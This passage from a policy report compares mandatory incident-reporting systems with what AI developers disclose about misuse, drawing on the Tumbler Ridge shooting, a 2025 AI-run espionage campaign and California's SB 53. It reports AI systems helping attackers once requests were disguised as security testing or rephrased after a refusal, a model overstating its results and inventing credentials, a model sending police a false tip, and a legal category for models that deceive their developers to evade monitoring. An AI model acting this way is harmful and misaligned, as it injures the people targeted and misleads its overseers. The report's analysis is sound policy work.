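The estimate is rough because few attorneys general published notices at the time and the list assigns each breach to the state where the firm has its headquarters. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 7% to 93%. More importantly, the figure of 483 excludes breaches that firms never detected and those they illegally concealed in every state. Retailers and other ordinary businesses had by far the lowest rate of reported breaches, about a ninth of the rate for health care. Their notices described 29 accidental disclosures, while the pattern across sectors would predict 51. These businesses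 probably email files to the wrong person about as often as other organizations do, so they seem likely to miss many of these mistakes or keep quiet about them.

Neither caps on penalties nor a customer's right to sue had a significant effect on reporting. Bisogni and colleagues infer that firms worry more about being caught in a deception than about the fine. That is plausible, but the interval for the right to sue includes a 35% increase in reports, so lawsuits may matter too.

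### What the GDPR counts can show

The GDPR sets one notification rule for the whole EU, yet reporting rates vary far more among its countries than among American states. According to the law firm DLA Piper's annual survey of European regulators, Dutch organizations reported 40,647 breaches between May 2018 and January 2020, while Italian organizations reported 1,886. Per resident, the Dutch figure is roughly 75 times as high. In the year to January 2025, Dutch organizations reported 33,471 breaches and German organizations 27,829, although Germany has more than four times as many people.

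These figures do not show which countries protect data better. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report, how much activity could go wrong, and how often it does go wrong. The Netherlands had a national notification duty from 2016, more than two years before the GDPR applied, so its organizations were used to reporting. Many of their notices concern a letter or email sent to the wrong person.

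A 75-fold difference is still informative, because breach rates in two rich EU countries can't plausibly differ by that much. Italian organizations were not reporting many of their breaches, Dutch ones were reporting many trivial ones, or both. A regulator would have to audit a sample of firms in each country to find out which.

Changes within one country are easier to interpret if reporting habits stay the same, but those habits may change. DLA Piper's average for Europe rose from 363 notifications a day to 443 in the year to January 2026, which could mean more attacks or more diligent reporting. If one country's developers file ten times as many misuse reports as another's, the difference could likewise mean more misuse or more diligent reporting.

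### Suspicious activity reports

American banks report too much. They must send FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, a suspicious activity report (SAR) about transactions of $5,000 or more that they have reason to suspect involve a crime or that have no apparent lawful purpose. Like a report of AI misuse, a SAR may concern an innocent customer. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*, financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs that year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022.

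Nobody knows what share of these reports investigators use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies largely don't record this, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which reports were useful. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting law, complains that FinCEN still doesn't publish the data needed to evaluate the law.

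In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, investigators followed up with the banks on a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports (SARs). This understates their use, since an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank. According to FinCEN, people under investigation in five FBI programs appeared in about 20,000 SARs in 2025, or 0.4% of the total. This also understates their use, because it leaves out every other agency and any report that becomes useful years later.

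The best argument for SARs is that they form an archive. Agencies searched FinCEN's reports 63.9 million times in 2025. Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened that year began with a bank's report, but in 88.6% of them FinCEN already held at least one report on the main subject. Investigators mostly consult the reports after something else has made them suspicious. The 88.6% overstates the usefulness of SARs, however, because it also counts reports on cash transactions above $10,000, which firms must file whether or not anything is suspicious. Firms file 21.5 million of these a year, so many business owners would have one on file anyway.

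Banks have a strong reason to file when in doubt. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank, whose failings included not reporting suspicious transactions. As in Takáts's model, banks are punished only for reports they fail to file. The rising number of reports fits his prediction, although growth in fraud and in electronic payments would also produce more reports.

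In October 2025, FinCEN tried to make it easier for banks not to file a report by telling them that they need not document that decision. The IRS takes part in teams in 94 judicial districts that pick out the reports worth pursuing, and in 2025 it started a program to give banks feedback. GAO has suggested raising the threshold for cash reports and removing some of the form's rarely used fields, which it thinks would save banks work without making the reports less useful.

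### The CyberTipline

The CyberTipline is closer still to a misuse reporting system, because the firms that report to it are technology companies, some of which develop AI. American platforms that learn of child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to police. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than three-quarters of them from five companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

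The total was 36.2 million in 2023. Much of the drop came from a change in how companies file. Meta (2026) explained in a letter to Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that it had begun grouping copies of the same viral image into a single report. Such grouping can lower the count by millions even if abuse does not fall.

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives police enough to act on and "informational" if it doesn't, or if the image is viral and already familiar. It counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, so the share of referrals is approximate. It was around four-fifths, up from 49% in 2022.

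A referral is a report that police could use, whether or not they do. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people at platforms, police forces, NCMEC and elsewhere. It cites estimates that 5% to 7.6% of the reports sent to American task forces lead to an arrest. An officer in one state estimated that 3.8% led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child facing blackmail. These percentages are low, but the number of reports is large, and most of the people interviewed thought the system was well worth keeping.

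Their main complaint was that a report about a child in danger can look exactly like one that leads nowhere. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes a typical morning for a detective with eight new reports. Three contain the same illegal meme, which people share as a bad joke, and take 15 minutes to close. The detective spends half an hour on another before realizing that the user "bobthecat4" is "bobthecat3" from a few weeks ago, whose case has already gone to another force. The detective also gets a search warrant to open a file that no platform employee has viewed, and finds the same meme.

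### Why platforms send poor reports

Platforms risk a fine if they miss something but face no penalty for reporting too much. Grossman and colleagues give the example of an explicit picture of a 22-year-old who could pass for 17. A moderator who lets it go may be breaking the law if the person turns out to be 17, so the platform reports it. The fine was up to $300,000 when they wrote, and Congress has since raised it. Officials in New Mexico had called many of Meta's tips "trash". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a Meta executive blamed federal law for the company's over-reporting.

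The law requires companies to report but leaves the contents of a report "at the sole discretion of the provider" (U.S. Code, 2022). A company can therefore comply fully without naming a suspect or a location. In 2025, more than 10% of the industry's reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offense took place. Only 4% of reports from Grindr, a dating app, included a location, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

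Platforms also rarely learn what happened to their reports. Police can record the outcome on a form that NCMEC provides, but few have time. One company told Grossman and colleagues that it had asked NCMEC three times how to improve and received no reply.

Some of this silence has a constitutional reason. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024) explains that a federal appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC is a government entity or agent. If NCMEC told platforms what to look for, their voluntary searches could become government searches, which generally require a warrant, and courts could exclude the evidence. NCMEC therefore hesitates to put its advice in writing. The Observatory suggests that another organization publish a list of the most useful fields: who uploaded the file and from which internet address, who the victim is,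 the file or chat itself, and the time.

American drafters of a duty to report AI misuse would face the same problem. Requiring a developer to report facts it already has seems fairly safe, but requiring it to search its users' conversations is riskier. This complicates penalizing developers that fall below a minimum standard of monitoring, because a standard meant to stop them from ignoring misuse could make the evidence they find inadmissible in court.

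An error by the recipient can also send police too many reports. Meta and NCMEC agreed in 2025 to mark some less serious cases as informational so they would not go to police task forces. Meta wrote that a coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway, and that fixing it cut the non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%.

Widening the duty to report has brought in both useful reports and useless ones. The REPORT Act of 2024 required platforms to report child sex trafficking and attempts to entice children. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, which NCMEC sees as a more realistic picture of the crime. But The Washington Times (2026) reports that police closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's, apparently in these new categories, because the reports contained too little information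 to open a case.

### A million reports from one company's training data

NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI in 2025. About 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services, and police could not use any of them.

Amazon collected pictures and videos from the public web to train its models. It used an automated scan to compare them with known child sex abuse material, then removed and reported apparent matches. The reports included no suspect or location. An NCMEC executive said Amazon had provided "very little to almost no information" about where the files came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

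Almost all of the reports were also wrong. Amazon's transparency report for 2025 lists 1,098,047 detections. Its staff reviewed them, confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.6%) as false positives. Amazon (2026) gave the same figures to Senator Grassley in April.

Amazon's reports are a clear example of performative reporting. Amazon reported what its scan detected, as the law seemed to require, but gave investigators nothing they could act on. Scanning the data was still worthwhile because it kept abuse material out of the models. The reports could have been useful too if they had included web addresses, which would have let NCMEC ask the sites to take the material down. Amazon later supplied the addresses it had for the confirmed files.

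The reports affected what the public believed. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes how newspapers took NCMEC's figures for early 2025 as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports in those six months involved no such images. For the whole year, about 182,000 reports, an eighth of the headline number, concerned people who possessed, made, or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. Another 133,000 had some link to AI, but the companies gave too little detail to identify it.

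Those 182,000 reports are evidence of serious misuse, but the total alone is misleading about that misuse. A misuse reporting law should therefore separate what a developer finds in its training data from what its users do, and require a person to check automated matches before they enter the statistics.

Amazon has since adopted this kind of check. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) quotes an NCMEC letter that credits Grassley's inquiry with "significantly improved" reports from eight companies. Amazon's staff now review matches from the public web before filing, and its reports include the source address. Grindr resent 7,000 old reports with locations and promised to redo another 54,000.

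The committee has an interest in this story, and the inquiry probably deserves only part of the credit, since NCMEC had already seen better reports from Amazon, Grindr and Elon Musk's xAI in the first months of 2026. More than 90% of xAI's reports were unusable at first, and the company resubmitted all of them after NCMEC complained to X Corp. The prospect of public embarrassment also seems to help. One platform told Grossman and colleagues that NCMEC's email about its bad reports was so kind that nobody realized how serious the problem was. The platform investigated only after learning that NCMEC would name it on a public list.

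### Changing the threshold for automated vehicles

Regulators can also reduce low-value reports by narrowing the duty, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did with crashes of automated vehicles. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been running in the 30 seconds before the crash, and to report serious ones within a day.

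By May 2022 companies had reported 392 driver-assistance crashes to NHTSA, 273 of them involving Teslas. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA also had no mileage figures from which to calculate crash rates. For both reasons, the counts don't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous. AI developers that monitor their users closely will likewise look bad because they find more misuse to report.

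A timely report can also mislead. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise reported the crash on time but left out the dragging. It later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, and they must report minor robotaxi crashes only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

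The new thresholds should reduce the number of reports per mile, but the size of the reduction can't be measured from the raw totals, because robotaxi fleets were growing quickly at the same time. Counting how many crashes from before June 2025 would still qualify under the new thresholds would give a better estimate. The $1,000 minimum is easy to defend because few people can learn much from a scratched bumper. Dropping the tow-away crashes loses more useful information, because a car that cannot drive away has usually hit something with force.

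### Telling a working system from a failing one

The number of reports reveals little about whether a reporting system works. Four other measures are more useful.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share acted on | Reports that led to a decision, divided by all reports | 5% to 7.6% of CyberTipline reports sent to US task forces led to an arrest |
| Time to action | Days from the firm's discovery to the recipient's decision | Breached firms took 44 days on average just to send the notice |
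| Duplicates | Repeated items, divided by all items | 52% of images and 72% of videos sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 were repeats |
| Learned of elsewhere | Incidents the recipient first heard of from another source, divided by all incidents it knows of | 44% of people in one survey had heard of a breach before the official notice came |

The first and last measures need to be read together. Suppose, as an invented example, that police in two countries each learn of 100 AI-assisted frauds a year. In the first country, developers file 40 reports and 20 of them reveal a fraud, so the share acted on is 50%. But police heard about the other 80 frauds from victims and banks, so developers report far too little. In the second country, developers file 9,000 reports and 90 reveal a fraud. The share acted on is only 1%, but just 10 frauds came to light in other ways. Whether the second system is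 better depends on how much work it takes to read 9,000 reports and how many innocent people they name. A federal employee whom Grossman and colleagues interviewed compared the CyberTipline to 911, where nobody expects every call to end in a prosecution.

Time to action should include the recipient's delay as well as the developer's, because a deadline for the developer achieves little if the report then sits in a queue for four months. The law used to require platforms to keep reported material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time police asked for it. The REPORT Act extended this period to a year.

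Duplicates need more care than the table suggests. Grouping a thousand copies of one meme makes sense, because reviewing each one would waste a detective's time. But two companies' independent reports on the same person are more useful together, so a system should link them instead of deleting one. NCMEC has begun linking reports that share an identifier, but some police forces use software that doesn't show the links.

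Recipients can calculate these measures only if they record what they did with each report and where they first heard of each incident. Most agencies that read SARs don't record this, and few officers who receive CyberTipline reports do. The simplest remedy would be to make officers choose an outcome from a short list before closing a report, and to send each company the totals for the reports it filed. This would take police a few seconds per report, which is reasonable for 1,000 reports a year but would add up to a substantial amount of time for a million.

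## What AI developers have disclosed about misuse

There is no equivalent of the CyberTipline for AI misuse. Most of what outsiders know about AI misuse comes from threat reports that a few large developers publish voluntarily. The rest comes mainly from journalists, lawsuits and, in the Tumbler Ridge case, a letter to a minister.

### The threat reports

OpenAI has published the longest series of misuse reports. In February 2024 it and Microsoft described how hackers working for four governments had used its models, and for the next two years OpenAI published a collection of cases roughly every four months. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams and other fraud, as well as four covert influence operations, in which people try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are. Later reports have been shorter and narrower. Those of June, August and October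 2026 describe five influence operations and no fraud or hacking.

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and its next full one in September 2026. That report covers seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. It describes some cases in detail. In one, a lone French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties and related organizations, got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, and built a site where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

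Google now publishes reports on misuse about once a quarter. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) appeared in November as an update to a January analysis, and new editions followed in February and May 2026. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page lists another edition. Google owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates computer break-ins for victims, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses evidence from those investigations and from Google's own model, Gemini. Google can therefore find misuse by investigating attacks, including misuse of other companies' models.

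Microsoft publishes an annual security report and occasional blog posts, but no regular series on misuse of its own AI services. In January 2025 it also revealed a lawsuit against a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI image service and sold access to others. A month later it named four of the alleged developers. A lawsuit is a slow way to disclose misuse, but it requires the company to put its evidence before a judge.

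The table lists what a reader can usually learn from a published case, whichever company wrote it.

| Element | Usually included | Often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The month or season of the activity | When the misuse began and when the developer first flagged it |
| Actor | Country and type, sometimes an organization | The evidence for the attribution |
| Harm | Targets, data stolen, audience reached | Money lost and people hurt |
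| Response | Accounts banned, safeguards changed | Whom the developer told, and when |
| Indicators | Web domains, network addresses or file names in many hacking cases | Account names in many influence operations |

Readers often can't tell whether a developer reported a case to anyone. At the start of its September report, Anthropic wrote that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry "where appropriate". It described six weapons cases, and a missile program in Yemen is the only one for which it said it had passed on information about the specific actor. It did not say, for example, whether it had told governments about the Russian team developing software for a swarm of attack drones.

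Developers sometimes have a good reason to be vague. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and techniques in its biology cases because the people involved are working scientists, whom it does not accuse of intending harm. In one of these cases, it shared its findings with government authorities and other AI developers. An official with the full file can learn from a case whose published version is nearly useless to the public.

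The most serious omission is total counts for each kind of misuse. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it may have banned others for the same reason. It has also published half-yearly totals of banned accounts, but these combine all kinds of violations, so readers can't tell how many users were planning fraud or violence.

The biology section of Anthropic's September report includes a more helpful figure. Anthropic's investigators searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have served harmful as well as beneficial purposes. Unlike the five detailed case studies beside it, this figure shows where Anthropic looked, for how long, and that most of what it found was harmless.

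### A strong entry and a weak one

Anthropic's account of a network of fake dating apps nearly meets the test for an informative report. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three in four profiles were AI personas running on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users had to pay to keep chatting, and the studio hired real people for video calls to reassure suspicious users.

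Anthropic could count the personas and messages in its own logs, so these figures are probably accurate. It also named many of the apps, listed web domains and other technical indicators, and privately gave Apple and Google details about the publishers and how the apps got past store review. With this information, Apple and Google could remove the apps, other AI developers whose models the studio used could close its accounts, and users who recognized an app could stop paying.

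The entry is weaker on timing. Its figures date from April, but the public report came out in September, and Anthropic didn't say when it sent its private notices. If Apple and Google heard in April, the delay in publication mattered little to them, but users may have kept paying for months. Anthropic also didn't estimate how much money was lost or name any police force or consumer agency it had told about the case.

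OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives readers much less to act on. It describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. One group wrote posts blaming data centers for higher electricity bills, and the other criticized American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it had banned, gave few dates, and provided screenshots and hashtags instead of a list of accounts. Most of the posts got little or no attention, and X had already suspended some of the accounts involved on its own.

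OpenAI argues in its defense that the campaigns show which arguments Chinese operators are testing. This could help researchers who follow such campaigns, and OpenAI did link one X account to images from an operation it had described in 2025. But the choice of cases also suits OpenAI, which needs data centers and benefits if people associate complaints about them with Chinese propaganda. The findings may well be true, but a company with less at stake might not have devoted 14 pages to them. OpenAI did acknowledge that the debate over data centers was legitimate and that many people's concerns were sincere.

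OpenAI's reports on influence operations can be more useful than this. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) named a fake think tank whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work, so the scholars concerned could object. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers a Russian campaign that set up a research center in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the center's local staff did not know whom they were working for. Staff who read OpenAI's report could find out and quit.

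### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be a hacking campaign using Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days, it determined the campaign's scope, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and brought in the authorities. On November 13, about two months after detection, it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

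Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Its operators passed the work off to Claude as legitimate security testing, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of it. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes invented login details that didn't work.

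Notifying the affected organizations before publishing was sensible. They needed to know within days because intruders might still have been in their systems, and publishing at the same time could have tipped off the hackers. For everyone else, the main news was that such an attack was possible, which was still worth knowing in November. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the method had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals.

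Many security researchers were less impressed because the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let a company check whether the same hackers had been in its own network. Anthropic also didn't name the victims or say exactly how many break-ins succeeded, so outsiders had to take the attribution and scale on trust. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. Readers could not have checked either version without the logs.

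Some of this criticism may have had an effect. Anthropic provided network addresses and other indicators for several of the hacking cases in its September 2026 report.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the attacker's first account in June 2025. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2026) summarizes. SeekYourSounds reports that OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to police only if the activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company decided that the account's activity did not meet that threshold and banned the account. OpenAI has defended a high threshold by arguing that an unexpected police visit can itself be distressing.

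On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local school, DW reports. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI happened to meet with British Columbia officials the next day. According to the province, and as SeekYourSounds also reports, the company didn't mention the banned account at the meeting but asked a day later how to contact the RCMP, Canada's federal police. OpenAI says it approached the police proactively. Both accounts can be true if the company had not yet connected the attacker with the account at the time of the meeting.

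The public learned of the ban from the press around February 20. The RCMP then confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a notice from MCAC, a Maryland center that collects intelligence for police. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the RCMP about the attacker's second account when it was discovered.

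Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on February 24 and came away disappointed, complaining that they had offered no "substantial new safety protocols" (quoted in Geist 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation if the company didn't change its approach quickly.

Two days later, O'Leary sent Solomon the letter, in which OpenAI said it would refer the account if the case arose today. Under the new standard, a threat can be credible even if the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

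It is still unclear when OpenAI changed its standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* says the letter describes work on the criteria over "the past several months". Global News asked for the exact date and didn't get one. The date matters because OpenAI could have reviewed the accounts it had banned without a referral if it had already relaxed the standard before February 10. That review might have brought the June account to the police in time.

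Solomon seems to have seen this problem. After meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he asked the company to apply the new rules to past cases as well, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026). It was not clear in early March whether OpenAI had agreed to this, but it had agreed to report on its new protocols and to bring Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing into its reviews of high-risk users. The federal government also reconvened an expert panel on online harms, The Logic reports.

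Altman apologized to the town in April. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Eby had already asked for a national threshold for when AI companies have to report.

Geist argues for more transparency instead of more reporting to police. For example, a developer could publish a yearly table showing how many accounts it flagged for violence, how many it banned, how many it referred to police and what standard it applied. If OpenAI had published such a table in 2025, critics could have challenged its threshold before the shooting. But the RCMP would not have learned about this particular user from a table, so publishing one can't replace referrals. OpenAI has promised to keep working on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", and whether it publishes such figures would be a good test of that promise.

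### What developers tell one another

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information. The agreement covers threats from people trying to attack or manipulate the models, capabilities that could cause serious harm, and vulnerabilities such as ways around a model's safeguards.

Developers need something like this because many abusers use several models, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes as increasingly common. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures. The company that supplied the picture model may have seen only requests for portraits.

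A biology case from May 2026 shows both the value and the limits of sharing information. Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. They also found that the platform's developer had built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them, and only the competitor could see what happened to those requests.

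Anthropic banned the accounts, told the affected developers and government authorities, and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location. Sharing this information probably made the platform more expensive to run, but the operator returned within days. Within weeks the platform was running on new identities, and its users were still reaching Claude through other companies' services that keep no record of conversations.

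Anthropic did not say whether it sent its warnings in these two cases through the Forum. Outsiders can't see how many warnings members exchange, how long they take to arrive or whether recipients act on them. They also can't see how often warnings reach developers outside the Forum, whose models a banned user might try next. The Forum could publish yearly totals of warnings sent and warnings acted on, and this would not help criminals.

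The agreement also seems a poor fit for a case like Tumbler Ridge. Its three categories suit jailbreaks and weapons-related capabilities better than a single person who may be planning a shooting. If one developer bans such a person, they can open an account with another developer, which may not know about the ban.

Publishing a case can also warn rival developers. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes how Anthropic's public account of an operation helped OpenAI link it to an actor OpenAI had already banned. Public reports also reach developers that don't belong to any forum, though usually later than a private message would.

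### What incident databases add

Several organizations collect AI incidents from public sources. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, gives each incident a number and gathers the published reports about it. The Tumbler Ridge incident is number 1375, and its file contains the full text of *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (O'Leary, 2026).

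Such a file keeps the letter available even if OpenAI removes it from its website, and lets researchers compare the case with similar ones. The databases also provide a check on the companies. If a harm appears in them repeatedly but never in a threat report, developers have either missed it or chosen to leave it out.

Incident databases can't show how common misuse is, because they include only published incidents. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, but no database could have included it until the press reported it in February 2026. The account would probably never have appeared in one if its owner had not attacked anyone.

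Trends in the number of reported cases are also unreliable. As with breach notifications, the number can rise because journalists cover a larger share of cases or because more people use AI, even if misuse per user is falling.

What counts as one incident also varies. The espionage campaign against about 30 organizations can count as one, and so can a single fake video of a politician. A total that includes both is at most a rough measure of news coverage.

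### What selection does to the record

Threat reports have a similar problem, but with two filters instead of one. A case appears only if the developer detects the misuse and then chooses to publish it. The table applies both filters to two kinds of misuse, using invented numbers.

| | Influence operations | Frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share detected | 60% | 10% |
| Share of detected cases published | 20% | 2% |
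| Published cases | 12 | 2 |

In this example, fraud is ten times as common as influence operations, but the reports would include six influence operations for every fraud. OpenAI's recent reports would look much as they do whether its users had stopped committing fraud or its investigators had found influence operations more interesting.

Anthropic is open about the second filter, writing that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. This is reasonable for a report meant to warn specialists about new methods, but it means that common and unsophisticated misuse will rarely appear. Misuse that embarrasses the developer may also be left out. Neither the seven areas in Anthropic's report nor the case studies in OpenAI's 2026 reports cover a person planning a shooting. OpenAI did explain its handling of Tumbler Ridge, but only after the press had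 revealed the ban.

Commercial interest may also influence what developers disclose. Anthropic devoted a long section to distillation, where it is the victim, and gave specific figures, including 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba. It argues that copied models endanger others too because they lack Claude's safeguards. That is a fair point, but Anthropic also has an obvious business reason to complain about being copied.

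The reports include cases that could hurt a developer's image, so they are not simply advertising. Anthropic admitted that Claude refused to help Chinese security officials with a surveillance report but, after they rephrased the request, produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for "control". It also disclosed that a consultant had used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Banning the consultant's account did not stop the platform, which runs on the agency's own computers with a different model.

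The first filter, detection, is harder to assess, because a developer can't publish what it never noticed. Outside tips offer some evidence of what developers miss. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources among the ways the company finds cases. Anthropic discovered a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic only after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group. The operator had been using Claude for daily broadcasts. If developers stated who noticed each case first, readers could see how often the developers' own monitoring had failed.

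The control incidents of 2026 suggest that such failures are common even when the developer is running the model itself. Anthropic took about two months to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Outsiders often hold independent evidence of control incidents. The police had the tip, and Hugging Face could search its own systems for signs of a break-in and announce what it found, whatever OpenAI chose to disclose. A pensioner who loses money to a fraudster has no evidence that a model was involved, so misuse is more likely than a control incident to stay hidden if the developer misses it or does not disclose it.

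Published cases can prove that a kind of misuse happens and set a minimum for how often, but they are much weaker evidence of changes in frequency. Anthropic writes that AI-run attacks have spread to every class of actor it investigated, but part of the reason may be that it improved its detection of such attacks after the 2025 espionage campaign. To separate real growth from better detection, a developer could review a random sample of, say, 500 flagged accounts each year, using the same criteria, and publish how many involved serious misuse. This would still leave out everything the monitors missed, but it would show more about frequency than publishing another dozen notable cases.

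## What current AI incident laws require and which misuse they miss

Developers chose which of those cases to publish. Since January 1, 2026, a California law has required them to report certain incidents to the state. A similar law takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027, and the European Union and China have their own rules. The US federal government has told developers to disclose incidents, but no federal law requires them to. Most of these rules cover disasters or AI systems that escape control, so an ordinary fraud, hack or threat rarely triggers a report.

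### California's SB 53

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much tougher bill than SB 53. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* notes that Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities. SB 53 adopted key elements of that report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch".

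The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The descriptions below condense the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Kind of incident | What has to happen | Can a user's misuse trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Somebody accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results | Only if the user is also an intruder |
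| Catastrophic harm | Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Yes |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Not normally |
| Deceptive model | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No |

California's rule on compromised weights is weak. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, the developer would have to tell the state only if someone was hurt, whereas the same law's whistleblower chapter also counts property damage. An ordinary user can trigger only the rule on catastrophic harm, so whether misuse must be reported depends almost entirely on how the law defines catastrophic risk.

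The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
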